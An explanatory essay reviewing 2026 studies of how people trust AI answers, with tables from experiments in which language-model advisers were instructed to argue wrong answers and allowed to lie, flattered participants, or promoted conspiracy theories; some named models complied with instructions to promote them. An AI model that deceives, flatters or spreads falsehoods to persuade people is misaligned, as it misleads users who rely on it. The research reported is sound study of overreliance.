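Many people who get news from AI know that it makes mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews that Northwestern University researchers held with 20 people. All 20 preferred AI to going directly to news publishers, mainly for convenience, although researcher Nick Hagar said they knew the answers were "not perfect". They used chatbots for an overview of a topic and still relied on established outlets for important stories. In a separate study, 53 interviewees also used chatbots to supplement news reporting.

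Skipping a check can be reasonable, because the chance of an error varies a lot with the question. The EBU found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. If a check took a minute and always caught such a problem, a reader would spend about 11 minutes for each problem found in the World Cup answers and about two minutes in the earthquake answers. Accepting answers to questions like the first and checking answers to questions like the second is therefore a good use of time.

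*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, though AI summaries above search results did worse. On such topics, a reader who switches from chatbots to ordinary search may see more falsehoods.

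But not everyone is making an informed choice. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. The assistants' results in 2025 did not justify complete trust. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How Google’s “Near-Accurate” AI Overviews Fuels Misinformation* mentions a report in which only 8% of people consistently cross-checked AI answers. That figure is harder to interpret, because checking every answer would often be a waste of time.

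Trust is more clearly misplaced when people rely on a familiar outlet's name instead of checking the source. Some of the Northwestern interviewees looked for outlets such as CNN or the New York Times in the citations, often without opening the links. One called trust "a transitive property", meaning that someone who trusts CNN can trust an AI that cites it. This reasoning holds only if the answer reliably matches the CNN article, and the audits show that it may not. Distrust can also spread from the AI to the source. In the BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, even though the assistant alone may have made the mistake.

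## Do people learn which answers to trust?

Asking an assistant hundreds of questions can teach someone when to believe it only if they find out which answers were right, and most people rarely check. Experiments can separate the effect of practice from that of feedback by telling some participants the correct answer after each question and telling others nothing.

### Practice with and without feedback

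*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

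The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5) with instructions to argue for one option and permission to make false statements. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of people who switched to its answer on that last question:

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
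|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments ended with a question that the participant had been very unsure about. Without feedback, about nine in ten people switched, whether the assistant had been right four times or wrong four times. Feedback made a difference, but 61% still followed an assistant that they had just seen fail on every question. (Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, since people had so little confidence in their first answers.)

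The third experiment is the strictest test, because the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The final question was also the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. People who got feedback followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, people followed the assistant with the bad record slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

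The 67% who trusted the assistant on the last question gave up a right answer, because the assistant was wrong. They probably should have believed it, though, given their experience so far. Two of their own four earlier answers, all given with high confidence, had turned out to be wrong, and the assistant had been right both times it disagreed with them. The feedback gave them an accurate picture of the assistant's record up to then, but the researchers had it answer the last question wrongly.

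People's trust started high and fell when they saw mistakes. In the first experiment, people sided with the assistant that was always right in 80% of its disagreements on the first question and 95% on the fourth. For the assistant that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, people got no feedback, and their trust didn't change systematically over the four questions. So practice alone taught people very little, as one would expect if plausible text is replacing knowledge.

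People sometimes judged an assistant's reliability well, but their decisions didn't reflect it, so a survey of their opinions would have suggested more caution than they showed. In the second experiment, people correctly estimated, without being told, that the helpful assistant had made fewer mistakes than the unhelpful one, but they followed both equally. In the first, people rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still took its advice.

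Feedback didn't help people work out why an assistant was wrong. After four false answers in a row, they thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the assistant was following instructions to mislead. Users can avoid the subjects on which an honest assistant is weak, but this may not protect them from a deceptive one, which may answer accurately until a lie is useful.

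### Human advisers and flattery

In the fourth experiment, some people took advice from another participant instead of GPT-5, and everyone received feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human adviser in 65%. When participants and their adviser disagreed on the first question, before either type of adviser had a track record, the AI's answer prevailed 83% of the time and the human adviser's 50%.

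A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. An AI that had always been right won the last disagreement 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. One explanation is that human advisers explained even right answers badly. When the researchers assigned them the correct side, they still made false statements, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", in 35% of conversations. GPT-5 did so in about 5%, and its messages were about four times as long.

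The comparison shows that a fluent explanation can help an adviser get credit for a good record. But the human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the subject, and the researchers told them which side to argue, so we can't conclude that people would prefer a chatbot to a doctor or an engineer.

Jones and colleagues also had a language model label what advisers did in each conversation. The odds that a person would switch were 1.8 times as high when the AI flattered them, after adjusting for the other features. Because a person's agreement might have prompted the flattery, the researchers also looked only at the AI's first message and adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation. In that analysis, the odds of switching were 2.5 times as high with flattery.

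That is still a correlation, because nobody assigned flattery at random. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, yet it won most of its disagreements. Sun and Wang did vary praise at random and found that it could make a chatbot seem insincere.

### Whether true claims persuade better

If false claims were harder to argue for, people could learn to doubt an assistant without feedback, by repeatedly noticing weak arguments. Jones and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive when arguing for true answers, but only where people were already confident. Across the four experiments, it persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 71% of the time. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the difference was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for people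 who were 90% confident.

Nearly all of the advantage came from people who were right to begin with. The more confident these people were, the harder they were to sway, while confident people with a wrong answer were almost as easy to correct as unsure ones. The advantage appeared only in conversations, as a one-line hint worked about as well for false answers as for true ones. Some of the advantage came from the AI abandoning its position, which it did in 8% of the conversations in which it had to argue for a falsehood and in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for the truth.

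This resistance didn't lead people to distrust the assistant. In the third experiment, people without feedback accepted 81% of true claims and 48% of false ones on the early questions where they disagreed with the assistant. Yet on the last question, they followed an assistant that had been wrong throughout as readily as one that had been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

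Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated about 91% of the theories false in the first three experiments. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. So for people without a firm view, the truth was no more persuasive than falsehood on average, which matches what Jones and colleagues found at low confidence.

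Arguments against the theories did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the model's side when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. What people would share differed even more. In the last experiment, the proportion willing to post something supporting their theory fell by 24 percentage points after the model argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after the model argued for it. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake.

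Trust in the AI was no guide to whether it had told the truth. In the first experiment, people's trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model promoted a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against one. (Over all four experiments, ratings of the model slightly favoured the version arguing against the theory, among conversations in which it followed its instructions.)

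How the model behaved affected people's beliefs far more than their ability to spot falsehoods did. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by about two thirds less, while its arguments against them lowered belief by about as much as before. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories when told to and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted the theories as instructed.

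Telling people the truth afterwards also worked. In the first experiment, a second conversation revealed the deception and rebutted the false claims, and belief dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. But people who pick up a falsehood from a chatbot rarely get a correction that comes immediately and addresses each false claim, as this one did.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

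*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied how having an AI available affects whether people say they don't know an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that are rarely written down, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

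In the experiment with the largest drop in "I don't know" answers, people gave them to 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. Across the groups that weren't paid for accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives all these figures together, but they don't all come from the same group of people. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell only from 17% to 1%, perhaps because asking people how sure they were had already encouraged them to guess, even without AI.

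If the confidence scale is read as a percentage, people without AI were about as accurate as they thought, with an average confidence of 30% and 28% of answers right. With AI, their average confidence was 76%, but they got only 10% right. They also gave up some answers that they would have got right alone, so they weren't using the AI only to fill gaps in what they knew.

Without payment, saying less often that one doesn't know isn't clearly a mistake. A wrong answer cost nothing, so anyone with a suggestion in front of them might as well type it in. Three of the experiments therefore paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and left "I don't know" at zero. Under that rule, answering pays only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. One of these experiments reminded people of the rule at every question, with these results (the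 last column is calculated from the other two):

| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Payment made people consult the AI on slightly fewer questions, 4.5 of the six instead of 5.3, and improved their results with it. But the rates imply that a typical person would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without. Answering was a sensible decision given how sure people with AI felt, but their confidence was mistaken, and people can't learn from a small payment for accuracy that their source is wrong.

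In a final experiment, participants saw the AI's answer automatically, much as a search engine shows a summary. "I don't know" responses still fell from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with it, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

### What payment and feedback change together

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments at the Wharton School, they gave people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

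People could consult an AI assistant while they worked on the problems. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. That gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6, so people were slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

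The third experiment paid one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and also told them after each problem whether they had been right. The table shows the share of problems that people solved, including those where they didn't consult the assistant:

| | No AI available | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
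| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. People also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92% instead of 88%, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. *d′*, calculated from these rates, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. This is one of the clearest improvements in people's judgement in these experiments.

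The improvement probably came from people working harder on the problems. The assistant's mistakes were random, so people couldn't use one wrong answer to predict whether the next would be wrong. They could check an answer only by solving the problem themselves, and those given payment and feedback also solved many more problems without any AI than the other group did. A wrong AI answer still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with having no AI, against 12 points in the other group. These gaps are rough because each person did only one problem without the assistant.

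Shaw and Nave changed payment and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. The film experiments found a small effect using payment without feedback, while Jones and colleagues found a large one using feedback without payment. Feedback therefore seems more important, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. For example, the film experiments asked about details people can't work out by thinking harder, such as the colour of a character's turtle.

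"Surrender" may also be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. Shaw and Nave counted any wrong answer taken from the AI as surrender, but the AI's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give unaided. Someone could think the problem through and reach the wrong answer before seeing the AI give the same one. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is therefore better evidence of the AI's influence than the 80% figure. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the researchers see AI as a third mode of human thought, as influential as intuition and deliberation. The experiments don't establish this, because they didn't compare the AI with a human adviser or a printed answer sheet.

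### Would following the AI be sensible elsewhere?

One objection is that these researchers arranged for the AI to fail. The participants didn't know this, and outside the laboratory they had probably used assistants that were usually right. GPT-4.5 could have answered many of Jones and colleagues' questions correctly if it hadn't been told to argue the wrong side. Newer models also often got the film questions right, except for the hardest one. People who defer to an assistant because assistants are generally accurate may be following a good rule, even though it misled them in these experiments.

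The objection is strong against the film experiments, because the AI in them was hardly ever right. They show how much harm a wrong answer can do, but not whether relying on AI is a bad policy. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses drop as sharply when the AI is usually correct. If they did, many of the answers that replaced them would be right.

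Shaw and Nave's design deals with the objection better, because it measures both the gain from right answers and the loss from wrong ones. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the rates in their first experiment imply that having the assistant available helps when

$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1-p) > 45.8$$

This is true whenever *p* is above about 36%. With payment and feedback, people did better unaided, and the threshold is about 53%. Most current assistants would exceed both thresholds on most everyday questions. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people in the first experiment would have solved about 67% of the problems, far more than they did alone. They would have done even better by consulting it every time and accepting every answer.

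So the objection justifies relying on AI, but it doesn't show that people can tell which answers to rely on. In this calculation, almost all the benefit comes from the AI's accuracy rather than from people's judgement.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an assistant that is reliable at first and then fails. The 917 participants answered questions about short online videos, such as news clips about the 2025 Louvre robbery. They could watch the videos, ask an AI with access to them, or do both. For one group, the AI was accurate for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

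While the AI was accurate, it raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points among people who hadn't watched the part of the video that contained the answer. When it became unreliable, this group's accuracy fell to around 20%, which was 29 to 32 points below that of people with no AI. Among people who had watched that part, the fall was only 5 to 9 points. People chose whether to watch, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that seeing the source protected those who watched.

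Participants' confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether the AI was right, wrong or absent. So people who had switched from the video to the assistant felt no doubt that would make them check its answer when it misled them. Skipping the video was understandable, since the assistant had been accurate in both earlier rounds, but it left them with nothing to compare the answer with.

Even this design doesn't match ordinary use, because the errors came all at once. When an assistant is wrong on one question in 20, at unpredictable moments, its users get better results on average and have less reason to stay alert. I expect people would catch an even smaller share of such errors, but none of these experiments tested that.

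### Feedback in everyday use

Jones and colleagues gave participants the right answer within moments, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Everyday feedback is much worse. Suppose someone asks an assistant 20 questions a day, 5% of the answers are wrong, and the person eventually learns the truth about one answer in 50. On average, they receive one wrong answer a day but discover one only every 50 days. If their questions are spread evenly over ten subjects, they discover an error in any given subject about every 500 days, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model.

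The errors people discover aren't a fair sample either. Someone given a wrong train time will find out at the station, but a wrong account of why an empire fell may never cause any trouble. It may take decades to find out that pension advice was bad. If a job application fails, the applicant can't tell whether the chatbot's advice was to blame. Users are therefore likely to learn most about the kinds of question where mistakes soon become obvious, and they may carry the resulting trust over to other kinds.

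Everyday users also have advantages that the participants lacked. They can look things up, which Jones and colleagues told participants not to do, excluding those who admitted to it. They can ask about subjects they know well, where evidence suggests they are harder to mislead. And they sometimes care a lot about the answer. But in the study by Yazan and colleagues, where people were free to check answers, they checked wrong ones no more often than right ones.

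Evidence is mixed on whether everyday experience with AI teaches people which answers to trust. Yazan and colleagues found that people who called themselves familiar with chatbots did worse when the chatbot was wrong, as did those who trusted chatbots more. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, frequent AI users changed their beliefs less than others did. But that finding combines arguments for and against the theories, so frequent users may have been more stubborn rather than better judges.

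Enjoying effortful thinking offered some protection in both the Wharton experiments and those of Jones and colleagues. People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start but were no harder to persuade, so knowing something about a subject apparently isn't enough to resist a fluent argument.

People can create their own feedback by checking some of the answers they get. To learn how reliable the answers are for a particular kind of question, they need to choose which ones to check at random, because checking only the suspicious ones would miss convincing errors. If 20 randomly chosen answers all turn out to be right, the error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit below 5% would take about 60 checks without a mistake, all on the same kind of question and the same version of the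 model.
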